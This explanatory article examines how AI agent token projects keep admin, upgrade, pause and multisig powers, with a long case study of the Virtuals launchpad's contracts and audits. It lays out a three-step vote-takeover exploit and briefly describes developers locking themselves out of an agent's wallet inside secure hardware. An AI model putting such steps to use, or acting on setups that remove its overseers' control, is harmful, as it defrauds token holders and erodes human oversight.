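# Admin keys, upgradeable contracts and multisig control in AI agent token projects

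## Who can change or stop a smart contract

An agent token is a tradable token that a crypto project markets as tied to a particular AI agent. The agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that can post, trade or pay without a person approving each step. Teams often keep ways to intervene, even in the many projects that describe their agents as autonomous. The contracts on the blockchain may include functions that only the team can call, and the agent runs on computers that somebody rents and can switch off. An agent's independence from the people who launched it therefore depends on specific permissions, and anyone can look up many of those that are on the blockchain.

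### Keys, owners and roles

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain jointly, so that none of them can rewrite it alone. A smart contract is a program stored on that ledger that runs when someone sends it a transaction. Most tokens on Ethereum and the chains that copy its design are smart contracts. Each holds a table of addresses and balances, plus a few functions that move amounts between addresses.

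People use private keys to act on the ledger. A private key is a long secret number from which software derives a public address, and anyone who knows the number can sign transactions for that address. The ledger records the signature but nothing about the signer. A contract also has an address, but no private key. Its code alone determines what it does, and by default anyone can call it.

A programmer can reserve a function for the team by starting it with a check that compares the caller's address with a stored one and cancels the transaction if they differ. The private key that controls the stored address is an admin key. The stored address can instead belong to another contract, which is how groups share control of the function.

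Projects assign these powers either to an owner or through roles. OpenZeppelin's *Access*, a manual page for a library of ready-made contracts that many projects build on, describes both methods. The simpler module, `Ownable`, lets one address call every restricted function. `AccessControl` splits the powers into named roles, so that one address may create new tokens while another may only pause transfers. Each role has an admin role, whose holders can grant or revoke it. By default, `DEFAULT_ADMIN_ROLE` administers every role, including itself, so an address that holds only this role can give itself all the others within minutes.

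For this reason, OpenZeppelin recommends an add-on that allows only one default admin at a time and delays any handover of the role, by three days in the manual's example. The delay applies only to the handover, so the current admin can still grant minting or pausing rights immediately, and token holders get no warning.

An admin can also renounce its power, which means giving it up permanently by assigning it to nobody. If an owner renounces, nobody can call the owner's functions again. Renouncing has a narrower effect in a contract that uses roles. Once the last default admin has gone, nobody can grant a role, but an address that already has the pausing role keeps it, and nobody else can take it away.

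### Code that a team can replace

Nobody can edit a contract's code once it is on Ethereum. *ContractTrace* (2024) explains that a new version needs a new address, and users would have to switch to it. Developers avoid this with an upgradeable proxy, a contract that keeps its address and data while an authorised party replaces the code it runs.

Developers can make a contract upgradeable by splitting it in two. Users send their transactions to the proxy, which has almost no functions of its own. It forwards any call that doesn't match one of them to a second contract, the implementation, and returns the result. The proxy does this using the `delegatecall` instruction, which runs the implementation's code on the proxy's own data and balance. The proxy therefore stores the record of who owns how many tokens, while the implementation supplies only the rules. To upgrade, the team deploys a new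 implementation and replaces the old address stored in the proxy with the new one, a change users won't notice unless they check.

The power to upgrade a contract is the broadest of all, because new code can read and rewrite everything in the proxy's storage. A party that can upgrade a token can therefore give itself the power to mint, freeze or confiscate tokens, even if the current code has no such function. An audit of the current implementation does not cover later versions.

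Teams do use their power to change a contract's code. *The Dark Side of Upgrades* (2025) counts 83,085 contracts on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain whose code had been changed, excluding those that could be changed but hadn't been. These contracts had only 20,902 distinct version histories, so many apparently went through the same versions as others.

A proxy has to keep the implementation's address in a place that new code will not overwrite by accident. Compilers number a contract's variables from zero upward and store them in that order. Ethereum's *ERC 1967*, a shared standard for proxies, puts the address at a position that this numbering will never reach, using the output of the hash function keccak256:

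`implementation slot = keccak256("eip1967.proxy.implementation") − 1`

Every proxy that follows the standard uses the same slot, so a block explorer (a website that displays the contents of a blockchain) can find the current code of any of them. A second slot holds the address of an admin, if there is one. RareSkills, which teaches contract programming, points out that the standard does not specify who may change these values or through which function.

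In a transparent proxy, the upgrade function is in the proxy itself. Ethereum identifies a function by only four bytes, so a function in the proxy may share its four bytes with an unrelated one in the implementation. The proxy would then intercept calls meant for the token, and a dishonest developer can plant such a clash as a back door. The transparent design prevents the interception by sorting calls according to the caller. The admin can upgrade and do nothing else, while calls from everybody else always go through to the implementation. OpenZeppelin's *Proxies* documents the current code, in which the admin is a small contract named `ProxyAdmin`. The owner of that contract is the party that can order an upgrade.

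A UUPS (Universal Upgradeable Proxy Standard) proxy keeps the upgrade function in the implementation contract, which makes the proxy itself small and cheap. OpenZeppelin now recommends this design over the transparent proxy. Permission to upgrade depends on a single check in the implementation, `_authorizeUpgrade`, which the programmer has to write and which normally allows the owner or the holder of a role to upgrade. Because the upgrade function can itself be replaced, a team can make the contract permanently non-upgradeable by moving to a version without that function. To prevent this from happening by mistake, OpenZeppelin's library rejects new code that has no upgrade mechanism, so a team that wants to lock the contract must deliberately bypass that test.

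Launchpads, the platforms whose contracts create and list agent tokens for many projects, need large numbers of near-identical contracts. They can create these as beacon proxies, which all look up their implementation in one shared contract, the beacon. The beacon's owner can change the code of every proxy in a single transaction. Launchpads can instead use minimal proxies, also known as clones, which always point to one fixed piece of code and which nobody can upgrade. A clone may still have an owner, though, and if the fixed code includes a pause function, every clone has that function permanently.

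Proxies are also vulnerable when first deployed. A normal contract sets its first owner in a constructor, code that runs once at deployment. Code behind a proxy cannot do this, so the team has to call a separate `initialize` function. If the team forgets, a stranger can call it and take over the contract.

### Pausing, blocking and sharing control

A pause function flips a stored switch, and every function that checks the switch then rejects calls until someone flips it back. What a pause stops depends on where the programmer put the checks. Token contracts usually check the switch before transfers, so nobody can sell during a pause. A launchpad may block new launches while existing tokens keep trading.

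A token contract with a blacklist checks the sender and recipient before each transfer and cancels the transfer if either address is on the list. A team that blacklists an agent's wallet prevents the agent from spending that token, but the wallet's other assets remain available.

If one person holds the only key, they can misuse these functions or have the key stolen, so many teams give control to a multisig, a wallet contract that acts only when a set number of its signers approve, such as three of five. The best-known multisig on Ethereum is Safe.

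A multisig often works with a timelock, a contract that delays an approved change for a fixed period. The signers queue the change, anyone can read it in the queue, and somebody executes it after the delay. Holders who dislike the change can sell before then if they are watching and transfers still work. Teams tend to leave the pause function outside the timelock because an emergency pause must take effect immediately, so a team may be able to freeze a token instantly even when upgrades have to wait.

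Similar control is possible without proxies on Solana, another chain where many agent tokens trade. Its tokens share one program, and each token is a data record, the mint, with up to two privileged addresses. The mint authority can create more units. The freeze authority can freeze individual holders' accounts, which is closer to a blacklist than to a general pause. Solana programs can also have an upgrade authority, who can replace a program's code without changing its address. The holder of any of these authorities can permanently remove it by setting it to none. Buyers often take the absence of mint and freeze authorities as proof that a token is safe. A newer version of the token program weakens that inference because it adds other optional powers, such as a permanent delegate who can move or burn anyone's units.

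### Four things a team may control

Projects that advertise an "agent" are usually referring to a token, a launchpad listing, a wallet and a running program. A team may control any of these without controlling the others, and stopping one does not necessarily stop the rest.

The token is the part of the project that buyers own. If the team pauses it, holders can no longer trade it, but the agent keeps running and can still post messages and spend other assets. The pause harms the agent indirectly, because an agent that sells its own token to pay for computing will run short of money if the pause lasts.

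A launchpad is a business with contracts and a website, and Virtuals is the largest. A launchpad's operator can refuse new tokens or remove an agent from the site. Tokens that already trade on an independent exchange keep trading there, unless the launchpad's contracts retain some power over them, such as through an upgrade beacon or a privileged role. The program that runs the agent may never have depended on the launchpad.

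The wallet holds the agent's money. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) describes payment systems being developed for such wallets, including x402, an open standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. If the wallet is an ordinary account, anyone with a copy of its private key controls it, and copies cannot be recalled. A team that wants to cut off its agent therefore has to move the funds to another address before the agent spends them. Nous Research's *Setting Your Pet Rock Free* describes how developers can shut themselves out of the wallet by letting the program generate its key inside a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that prevents the machine's operator from reading or altering the program it runs. If the wallet is a contract, its owner may be able to use a single transaction to revoke the agent's permission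 to spend. In either case, an agent that loses access to its money can still do anything that is free.

The runtime is the servers, model access and credentials that let the agent act, and it normally sits off the blockchain. Shutting it down stops the agent, which none of the measures above does directly. Several parties may be able to do this. The team or its hosting company can shut down the server, a model provider can close the account, and a social network can ban the agent's profile, which stops an agent that only posts. The token still trades and the wallet keeps its balance, but nobody can ever spend that balance if the only copy of the private key was on the lost server.

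*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, rejects the common claim that an AI agent is autonomous because it has a wallet. It distinguishes intelligence autonomy, which current agents have to a substantial degree, from execution autonomy, which they lack as long as an administrator can shut down their servers. A wallet provides neither, but it does add automation by letting the agent trade and pay without a human approving each transaction.

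### Checking a live contract

In a hypothetical case, a project sells an agent token on Base, an Ethereum-style chain run by the exchange Coinbase, and advertises that it has renounced ownership of the contract. A buyer can check this in perhaps half an hour with Basescan, a block explorer for Base.

The buyer starts at the token's address. The explorer usually recognises a proxy and displays its implementation, but the request `eth_getStorageAt`, which any node of the network answers, gives the contents of a slot directly. These are the positions that the Ethereum standard reserves:

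```
implementation  0x360894a13ba1a3210667c828492db98dca3e2076cc3735a920a3ca505d382bbc
beacon          0xa3f0ad74e5423aebfd80d3ef4346578335a9a72aeaee59ff6cb3582b35133d50
admin           0xb53127684a568b3173ae13b9f8a6016e243e63b6e8ee1178d6a717850b5d6103
```

Each reply is 64 hexadecimal digits, and the last 40 are an address. If the implementation slot and the beacon slot are both zero, the contract may be a clone, a proxy that ignores the standard, or not a proxy at all. *A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) reproduces a nonstandard proxy that fetches the implementation's address from another contract. According to EVM Research's *eip 1967 reserved storage slots prevent proxy implementation address collisions*, an unsigned wiki page, attackers have fooled monitoring tools that also check older slots by leaving a harmless address there. Reading the standard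 slots directly avoids this problem.

Where the buyer has to look next depends on the design.

| Design | Where the code's address sits | Where to find who may replace the code |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent proxy | Implementation slot | Admin slot, then `owner()` on the `ProxyAdmin` contract |
| UUPS proxy | Implementation slot | The check in `_authorizeUpgrade`, then the owner or role it refers to |
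| Beacon proxy | Beacon slot, then `implementation()` on the beacon | `owner()` on the beacon |
| Minimal proxy (clone) | Inside the clone's own fixed code | Nobody may replace it |

In the invented case, the admin slot holds an address, which suggests that the token uses a transparent proxy. The buyer calls `owner()` on the token and gets zero, as advertised. This call has to go to the proxy's address, because the implementation has separate storage and any owner recorded there is irrelevant to the token. The buyer then calls `owner()` on the `ProxyAdmin` and gets a live address, which can replace the token's entire code. The project's statement about ownership was true, but buyers could learn almost nothing from it about who can change the token.

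The buyer has to check roles separately. If the team has published the implementation's source code, the buyer can see which functions check for a role. The basic version of `AccessControl` doesn't list role holders, so the buyer looks for them in the contract's event log. Each `RoleGranted` entry gives the role, the address that received it and the address that granted it, and a later `RoleRevoked` entry cancels the grant. The log shows roles as hashes, which the buyer matches to names in the source code, except for the default admin role, which appears as a row of zeros. A grant that hasn't been revoked could, for example, give a second address the right to pause the contract.

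An address without code is an ordinary account controlled by a single private key. Since 2025 such accounts can also carry a short pointer to code, which begins with `0xef0100`, but the key still controls them. The pausing address has no code, so one key can freeze the token at any moment. The owner of the `ProxyAdmin` does have code and is a timelock, according to its source code. Its `getMinDelay()` function returns 172,800 seconds, or two days, and its role-grant events show that only a Safe can queue changes.

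On the Safe, `getThreshold()` returns 3 and `getOwners()` returns five addresses. The buyer should also check for modules, which are contracts the Safe has authorised to send transactions from it without signatures. A badly written module can make a three-of-five wallet less secure than a single key. This Safe has no modules, so three signers are needed to replace the code, and they must give two days' notice. The holder of one key can stop all transfers without notice.

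Five signer addresses may belong to five people or to one person with five keys on the same laptop, and a block explorer doesn't show which. An account controlled by several people can also look like an ordinary one, because they can split a single key cryptographically. The ledger doesn't show who has copied a key or whether the signers read what they approve.

The standard recommends, but does not require, that contracts log each change of implementation or admin, and dishonest code may log nothing or log something false. Even in honest code, the admin slot may not show the true admin. OpenZeppelin warns that the true admin never changes in its current transparent proxies, but the implementation can overwrite the slot. Each finding is also only current when it is read, since a new grant in the next block can overturn it. The procedure covers only contracts, so a buyer who completes it will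 still not know who runs the server or who has the password to the agent's social media account.

### Truth Terminal and the wave of late 2024

The agent-token wave of late 2024 took off with Truth Terminal, a bot on X that Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, had built on an open Llama model. That summer the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin, as Helm reported in The Information. In October traders created a token, GOAT, in response to its posts; the bot did not issue it, according to Agnew, in *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. The GOAT in the bot's wallet was soon worth over $1 million, and *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* treats it as the most famous case of an agent with a crypto wallet. The Daily Dot could not establish that the bot used the wallet itself, and observed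 that whoever was in control had moved most of the bitcoin on through other wallets. On 20 October a spelling mistake in one post led traders to suspect a human author, and GOAT fell by nearly 60 percent. As traders reacted, Ayrey said that he controlled the wallet and planned to transfer it to a legal entity, as The Defiant's *Human-like Typo By AI Millionaire Nukes Token* reported. He also insisted that the bot wrote all its own posts, which is compatible with his telling Agnew that he selects among the branches of text the model produces. All Global News' *Truth Terminal*, a weak second-hand account, describes a stricter arrangement for the bitcoin, in which both Ayrey and a "Truth Terminal council" had to consent to withdrawals. In both versions people decided whether money left the wallet. By the following January a foundation existed and had sold part of the bot's holdings of another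 token, FARTCOIN, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, and Ayrey still listed a sustainable council structure among the things to build.

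## The Virtuals launchpad and the powers its contracts reserve

Traders created GOAT on their own initiative, so no contract tied the token to Truth Terminal. Virtuals Protocol, the largest launchpad, builds that connection into its product. Its contracts create each agent's token together with a voting system and a wallet, and they reserve certain powers for the platform.

Virtuals began as PathDAO, a gaming guild that Jansen Teng and Wee Kee Tiew founded in 2021, and turned to AI agents in late 2023. People have since used it to create more than 18,000 agents, most of them now inactive. These figures come from Own Your Mind's *Virtuals Protocol*, a fairly critical review by a site that discloses owning VIRTUAL, the platform's currency. Virtuals operates on several chains, mainly Base.

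### What the factory creates for each agent

A new token usually starts on a bonding curve, a contract that sells it at a price that rises as people buy. Own Your Mind describes the original terms, under which a creator paid 100 VIRTUAL to launch a token. Once the curve had taken in 42,000 VIRTUAL, the token "graduated" to Uniswap, a contract-based exchange where anyone can trade. Virtuals has changed its launch rules several times since.

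The agent's lasting contracts come from a factory, which is a contract that deploys other contracts. Code4rena, a company that runs contests in which independent researchers search code for faults, examined several versions of it. Code4rena's *Virtuals Protocol Findings & Analysis Report* (2025) reproduces the central function of one version, `executeApplication`, which works through seven steps:

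1. It creates the agent token.
2. It opens a trading pool and deposits the first liquidity, a stock of the agent token and VIRTUAL that traders can buy from and sell to. The depositor receives pool tokens as a receipt.
3. It creates a voting token, which people obtain by staking (locking up) their pool tokens.
4. It creates a DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation. This is a contract in which holders of the voting token decide on proposals about the agent.
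5. It mints an NFT, a one-of-a-kind token that represents the agent, and stores the addresses of the agent token, pool, DAO and founder with it.
6. It creates a token-bound account, a wallet contract attached to that NFT.
7. It stakes the pool tokens from the first deposit, which produces the first votes.

The live factories log an event each time they do this. Token Terminal, a data company, publishes these events for Base, including each new agent's governance token and liquidity pool.

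The agent tokens appear to be minimal proxies, whose code, including any privileged functions, cannot be changed after deployment. CryptoNewz's *Virtuals Protocol Fixes Critical Bug, Rewards Security Researcher*, on a bug that Virtuals fixed in January 2025, reports that the AgentFactoryV3 contract creates the tokens with the Clones library.

Virtuals markets its agents as co-owned, and Coin Bureau's *Virtuals Protocol Review 2025* says that buying an agent's token gives governance rights. In the audited code, a buyer gets a vote only after depositing the token in the pool along with some VIRTUAL and then staking the receipt. The creator's side can prevent this through `canStake`, a yes-or-no setting in `executeApplication`. If it is off, the voting token treats the agent as private and accepts only the first stake, so whoever receives the votes from that stake has all of them.

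Even a public agent's votes can be concentrated. One contestant in the Code4rena review ran a test against a live agent token on Base and labelled the deployer's address as the main holder of the agent's voting tokens.

### The vault that holds the agent's NFT

A token-bound account is a wallet tied to an NFT under the Ethereum standard ERC-6551. It has no private key. When it receives an instruction to send money or call another contract, it checks who currently owns the NFT and normally acts only if the instruction came from that owner. Whoever buys the NFT therefore gets the wallet and everything in it.

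The standard also allows different code for the account, such as code that temporarily locks withdrawals. *Security Audit Report for VIRTUAL Protocol* (Jiang, 2024), by the security firm PeckShield, reproduces the code of an early factory contract in which each applicant supplied the address of the account's code, so the rules could vary from one agent to another.

In the code that Code4rena reviewed, an agent's NFT goes to a stored address called `_vault` rather than to the agent's founder. The founder appears only in the agent's record and as its first validator, someone who reviews contributions to the agent. Neither gives the founder any control over the wallet.

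With the ordinary account code, whoever controls the vault can withdraw the entire balance of an agent's token-bound account without approval from the founder or token holders and without a signature from the agent's program. The program can spend from the account only if the vault's controller signs for it or has given it a way to act. Any wallet controlled by the agent's own key would have to be separate from this account, and emptying one would not affect the other.

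When users pay to send prompts to an agent, Virtuals' AgentInference contract transfers each payment to the agent's token-bound account. One high-severity finding in the Code4rena report is an error in this contract that could send a payment to the wrong agent or to an address that nobody controls.

It is unknown who controls the live vault. The source code doesn't show the vault's address, which is a stored value that an administrator can set. In the 2024 version, only the holder of the default admin role can change it by calling `setVault`. According to Jiang, Virtuals told PeckShield that it planned to assign its admin role to a multisig managed by Fireblocks, a custody company. That plan covered the account that administers the contracts, which may not be the account that holds the NFTs. Changing the vault address would redirect the NFTs of agents created later but wouldn't move existing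 ones.

Anyone can look up the current holder by calling `ownerOf` on the live NFT contract with an agent's number. If the holder is a Safe, its signers and threshold are visible. An address without code would be harder to interpret, because its key could belong to one party or be split among several, as in the wallets Fireblocks is known for.

Upgradeable contracts may offer a second route to the wallets. Jiang notes that Virtuals put a number of contracts behind proxies so that it could upgrade them, and uses the NFT contract as the example. If the live NFT contract is still upgradeable, whoever can upgrade it could make themselves the owner of every agent's NFT and so take over all the token-bound accounts, even without access to the vault.

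### Powers before and after graduation

The contracts reserve other powers over the token and the launchpad. The table lists the main ones in the source code that Code4rena and Jiang reviewed. The live contracts may differ.

| Function | Who may use it | What it does | After graduation |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mint` on the agent NFT | Holder of `MINTER_ROLE` | Registers a new agent | Affects new agents only |
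| `stake` on the voting token | Anyone, unless `isBlacklisted` returns true for the agent | Gives votes in the agent's DAO | Block still applies |
| `burnFrom` on the curve token | The token's owner | Destroys tokens in any holder's balance | Ends for holders who have exchanged their tokens |
| `sell` on the curve's router | Holder of `EXECUTOR_ROLE` | Sells tokens back to the curve | No longer needed |
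| `setProjectTaxRates` and `setProjectTaxRecipient` on the agent token | The token's administrators | Set the tax on trades and who receives it | Still applies |
| `setVault` and `setImplementations` on the factory | Default admin | Choose who receives new NFTs and which code new agents use | Affects new agents only |
| `withdrawValidatorPoolRewards` on the reward contract | Governance address | Sends leftover validator rewards to any address | Still applies |

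On this contract, `MINTER_ROLE` lets its holder mint NFTs but not increase a token's supply. If the role's administrator revoked it from the factory, nobody could launch another agent through that factory, but existing agents would continue as before.

The blacklist is also narrower than those in ordinary token contracts, which block transfers. It only blocks staking. When someone tries to stake, the voting token checks the NFT contract's list and rejects the stake if the agent is on it, so voting power stays with the people who already have it. The agent's token still trades, and its wallet and program are unaffected. The finding that quotes this check omits the function that changes the list, so it doesn't show who can blacklist an agent.

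The harshest of these powers is burning holders' tokens. Buyers on the bonding curve receive a provisional token, which they exchange for the real agent token after graduation. The Bonding contract's `unwrapToken` function burns a holder's provisional tokens and sends the holder the same number of agent tokens in a single transaction. Anyone can call it for any list of holders without their consent.

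Holders lose nothing in that exchange. However, `burnFrom` does not require that they receive replacement tokens. Only the owner of the provisional token can call it, and that owner must be the Bonding contract, because the exchange would otherwise fail. Holders are therefore safe as long as the Bonding contract has no other code that burns their tokens. If somebody can upgrade the live Bonding contract, they could add such code, and holders would have to trust them not to.

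Selling on the curve also depends on a role. The router accepts calls to `sell` only from addresses with `EXECUTOR_ROLE`, so ordinary holders have to sell through the platform's own contract. The role's administrator could revoke that contract's role, which would prevent everyone from selling back to any curve that uses the router. This would act as a pause function for all tokens that have not yet graduated, although the code contains nothing under that name. Holders could still send their tokens to each other.

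This control ends at graduation, because anyone can trade in Uniswap's pools. Virtuals doesn't fully control when a token graduates. A contestant showed in another finding in the Code4rena report that someone could borrow a large amount of VIRTUAL, push a new token over the graduation threshold, sell on the open market and repay the loan, all in one transaction.

The taxes continue, and each agent token can take a percentage of purchases and sales. If the sell tax were close to 100 percent, people could still transfer the token but would get almost nothing for selling it. The function names in the audit don't show whether the code limits the rate. Virtuals has used very high rates for a defensible purpose. According to Own Your Mind, the tax in Unicorn, the launch system Virtuals introduced in late 2025, starts at 99 percent and falls by one point a minute to 1 percent, to deter bots that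 buy in the first seconds.

Virtuals has also worked on moving the tax into the exchange. The audit firm Cantina drafted a review of Virtuals' AutoTaxHook contract, which is built for Uniswap v4. A hook is a contract that a pool calls at set points, such as after each trade. If a graduated token's main pool uses such a hook, the tax applies there even if the token's own code has none.

Unlike these powers, the factory's settings apply to agents that don't exist yet. `setImplementations` sets which code the factory copies for new tokens and DAOs. An administrator cannot use it to alter a clone that already trades, but new Virtuals tokens may have different rules from those a buyer has already studied.

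The reserved functions differ in how much freedom they give the caller. In the 2024 factory, either the applicant or the holder of `WITHDRAW_ROLE` can call `withdraw` to refund the deposit for an agent that has not launched, but the refund always goes to the applicant. By contrast, `withdrawValidatorPoolRewards` sends the whole balance to whatever address the governance account names.

### What the auditors reported

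PeckShield listed seven issues in its audit, three of medium severity and four of low. One of the medium issues, "Trust Issue of Admin Keys", concerned misuse of the privileged account, which PeckShield rated as unlikely but high in impact. It recommended transferring the account to a DAO-like governance contract and adding timelocks to privileged changes.

PeckShield marked the issue as mitigated because the team planned to use the Fireblocks multisig. This is weaker than the recommended measure, because a multisig without a timelock leaves the signers with the same powers as before and gives token holders no warning.

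Two Code4rena contests followed in 2025. Code4rena's *Virtuals Protocol* (2025) lists a private contest from 19 February to 5 March with $60,000 in awards, but Code4rena has not published the details. The second ran from 17 April to 7 May and covered 43 contracts with 5,238 lines of code. Contestants found 32 separate vulnerabilities. Code4rena rated 6 of them high severity and 26 medium.

One of the high-severity findings let a stranger take over a holder's votes. Voting tokens of this type can be delegated, which means that one person holds them and another casts the votes. The `stake` function lets the caller name both a receiver for the new voting tokens and a delegate, and it doesn't check that the receiver agrees. An attacker could therefore:

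1. obtain a tiny amount of the agent's pool token;
2. stake one unit of it, a billionth of a billionth of a token, in the name of a large holder;
3. name the attacker's own address as the delegate.

The large holder receives one more unit of voting token, and the function moves all of that holder's votes to the attacker. The attacker could repeat this with several large holders to collect a majority and pass a proposal. BowTiedOriole, the contestant who submitted the finding, tested it on a copy of the live Base chain, where a single unit was enough to take the main holder's votes. The test therefore gave evidence of the flaw in a deployed contract as well as in the source code. The proposed fix would change the delegate only when people stake for themselves.

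A victim could presumably delegate the votes back, but might be too late. According to the code in Jiang, the DAO counts the votes each address had at a fixed moment near the start of a proposal, so an attacker who controls the votes at that moment keeps them for that entire proposal.

Virtuals marked all six high-severity findings as "informative", and the Code4rena report records no fix for any of them. The label doesn't show whether the team disagreed with the ratings, had stopped relying on the affected functions or intended to change them later.

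Unless the DAO controls the live vault, stealing votes would not by itself give an attacker the agent's money, because the vault rather than the DAO holds the NFT. But the attacker could influence decisions about the agent's development, which the community is supposed to control. Other high-severity findings also concerned governance. Anyone could add a validator to an agent, and new validators started with a perfect attendance score, so they could collect full rewards without having voted.

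Cantina's *Virtuals Protocol Security Audit Overview* covers later code and contains only minor remarks, one of which concerns upgrades. The AgentFactoryV5 contract inherited a version of the access-control module meant for non-upgradeable contracts, and the Genesis contract mixed upgradeable and non-upgradeable modules. The reviewer, Joran Honig, advised Virtuals to use the upgradeable versions for contracts it intends to upgrade, but judged the issue's practical impact to be limited.

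Own Your Mind cites this audit as evidence that the team can modify the contracts on Base. The audit's remark shows that upgrades were part of the design, but not which live contracts are behind proxies. According to the same audit, Genesis could run behind a proxy, but the code deploys a complete new copy for each launch. Another reviewer complained that this wasted money on fees.

Since 31 July 2025 Virtuals has also offered up to $200,000 to people who report faults. The terms, published in Immunefi's *Virtuals Protocol* (2025), cover twelve contracts, including the bonding contract, two factories and the agent NFT. They list vote manipulation as a critical impact, which seems inconsistent with the "informative" label on the vote takeover.

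The bounty terms exclude "impacts involving centralization risks", along with attacks that need leaked keys or access to privileged addresses. A researcher who reported that one administrator could drain every agent's wallet would earn nothing. The exclusions appear under a heading for default rules, so they aren't specific to Virtuals. Bounties pay for mistakes in code, which don't include reserved powers that work as designed. A long record of audits and bounties therefore doesn't reduce the power of the people who hold the keys.

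### Who administers the live contracts

The VIRTUAL token has the clearest status. Cyberscope, a security company, lists it as a non-proxy contract with renounced ownership, but at least one privileged address remains on Base. Base's bridge contract can mint VIRTUAL, and the Code4rena report's test of the vote takeover gets its tokens by impersonating that contract and calling `mint`. A bridge needs the ability to mint so that it can create tokens on one chain when somebody locks them on another. This power doesn't affect the agents, because VIRTUAL's contract doesn't control their tokens or wallets.

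The current administrators of the factories, the agent NFT and the bonding contract are unconfirmed. The audits show that Virtuals planned for upgrades and that the default admin has wide powers, but not who holds that role now, whether a timelock delays the admin's actions or whether the team ever set up the Fireblocks multisig.

Own Your Mind reports that the contracts' source code is verified on Basescan, so the method from the previous section applies. The NFT contract is the best place to begin, because whoever controls it may also control every token-bound account. The Bonding contract and the router need separate checks, because each can have a different administrator.

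Virtuals also keeps adding products, and findings about one set of contracts don't carry over to the next. Forkast's *Virtuals Protocol* describes a newer launchpad, Occupy, that pairs each agent token with a tokenised stock. Occupy sends 40 percent of trading fees to a treasury governed by a ten-seat "AI Senate" elected by token holders.

### GAME and the agent Luna

None of the contracts above runs an agent. GAME (Generative Autonomous Multimodal Entities) runs the agents that use Virtuals' hosted service. Its high-level planner turns an agent's goal into tasks, and low-level planners carry them out by calling language models such as Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen.

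GAME runs on Virtuals' servers, according to Own Your Mind. The company also stores the agents' personalities, memories, voices and appearance there, chooses which models are available and can modify how an agent is deployed. Its staff could therefore stop a hosted agent by refusing to serve it, or alter its behaviour by changing its model or instructions. Neither action would require an admin key or leave a record on the blockchain.

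Developers can experiment on their own machines with a software kit, but the review found that agents in regular operation still needed Virtuals' servers. The details deserve some caution because they come from a reviewer and not from the company's technical documentation, although dependence on the company's servers follows from the nature of a hosted service.

Luna, one of the platform's best-known agents, is an online performer with about 500,000 followers on TikTok. Its token once had a market value of more than $130 million. *Own Your Mind* describes Luna as streaming autonomously. Similarly, what appears to be the company's own profile in Cypherhunter's *Virtuals Protocol* calls the company's agents in general "autonomous in their planning and goal achievement" and mentions collecting gifts on TikTok and using on-chain wallets.

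The description could be accurate in the sense that a program may well choose what to say in a stream without a person approving each line. But it only concerns planning, which doesn't require control over the servers, the TikTok account or the wallet. If Luna runs on GAME, Virtuals can switch it off. TikTok can end the streams by closing the account, whoever runs the program. Using a wallet is also different from controlling it, especially if the wallet is a token-bound account whose NFT is in the platform's vault. Viewers cannot tell from a stream how often people intervene.

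Own Your Mind's stronger warning, that every agent would stop if GAME failed, is too broad for newer agents. Virtuals now has an Agent Commerce Protocol, through which agents hire and pay one another, and its software can run on a user's own computer. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *virtuals-protocol-acp* (2026), a 3 April security check of that software, found that it loads the code for an agent's services from the user's files, which also contain the agent's Virtuals API key and session tokens in plain text.

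With this arrangement, the user can stop the agent by closing the program and change it by editing a file. Virtuals could presumably cancel the API key, which would cut the agent off from the company's services but leave the program running. Anyone who copied the key could impersonate the agent on those services.

Base's developer guide *Virtuals Plugin* describes Virtuals as a platform for autonomous agents that can hold payment cards and make transactions. People remain involved in managing these agents. Before an assistant program can use its tools, it must log in with the user's crypto wallet, and the user must approve the login. The approval covers a whole session, so the user needn't confirm every later step.

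### "Immutable" contributions and votes on upgrades

Virtuals' Immutable Contribution Vault records what people have added to an agent, such as models and training data. Binance's *What Is the Virtuals Protocol (VIRTUAL)?* explains that the vault stores these contributions on the blockchain and serves as a ledger for sharing revenue. It is different from the `_vault` address that holds the NFTs.

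The on-chain record of a contribution is mostly a description. *Virtual Protocol, create co-ownership AI agents* (rya-sge, 2024) explains that each submission produces an NFT with details such as its type and version. The details are stored on IPFS, a file-sharing network. If the DAO accepts the contribution, a second contract mints another NFT into the agent's token-bound account. The holder of the agent's NFT normally controls that account, but could move these records out only if the contract allows transfers.

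A contribution's recorded value can change, even if the record of its submission is permanent. The system gives each contribution an impact score, which affects the contributor's rewards. When a model builds on a dataset, the code splits the score between them according to a weight that an administrator can change with `setDatasetImpactWeight`. Another function, `updateImpact`, recalculates old scores with the new weight, so a contributor's share could change long after the vote. In the version that Code4rena reviewed, anyone could call `updateImpact`.

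The record may also be unreliable from the start, because the person who made a proposal could mint its contribution NFT directly and enter false details, such as the wrong dataset. A comment in that contract describes an admin who can create contribution proposals without votes, although the contestant who quoted it found little documentation of how this was meant to work. Even if the record is accurate, nobody has to use the contribution, since the hosted agent runs whichever model the company's servers load.

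The *Virtuals Protocol white paper*, a document of the kind companies publish when they seek to have a token traded in the European Union, uses more careful language. It says holders can "participate in decisions" about technical upgrades, the treasury and economic parameters by locking VIRTUAL in exchange for votes. Larger amounts and longer lock-ups earn more votes. This is compatible with the audits, because holders can only vote on upgrades if somebody is able to upgrade the system.

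Own Your Mind describes the procedure for platform votes as 72 hours of comments followed by 72 hours of voting, with a quorum of 25 percent. Only wallets with at least 0.10 percent of the supply can make proposals. These votes are separate from those in each agent's DAO.

A vote changes a contract only if an account with the necessary permission carries out the result. If a governance contract has the admin role, it can carry out a successful proposal itself, and the team cannot ignore the result or make changes without a vote. If a multisig has the role, its signers can ignore a vote or act without one. In 2024, Jiang advised moving the role to a governance contract. The role events of the live contracts would show whether Virtuals has done so.

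## Three other launchpads: Capx, Agentverse and Clanker

Other launchpads reserve different powers than Virtuals does. On Capx, the named owner of an agent token has no special powers over it. Clanker fixes each token's code but allows some of the terms around it to change. Fetch.ai's Agentverse gives a multisig control over at least some settings.

### Capx's powerless token owner

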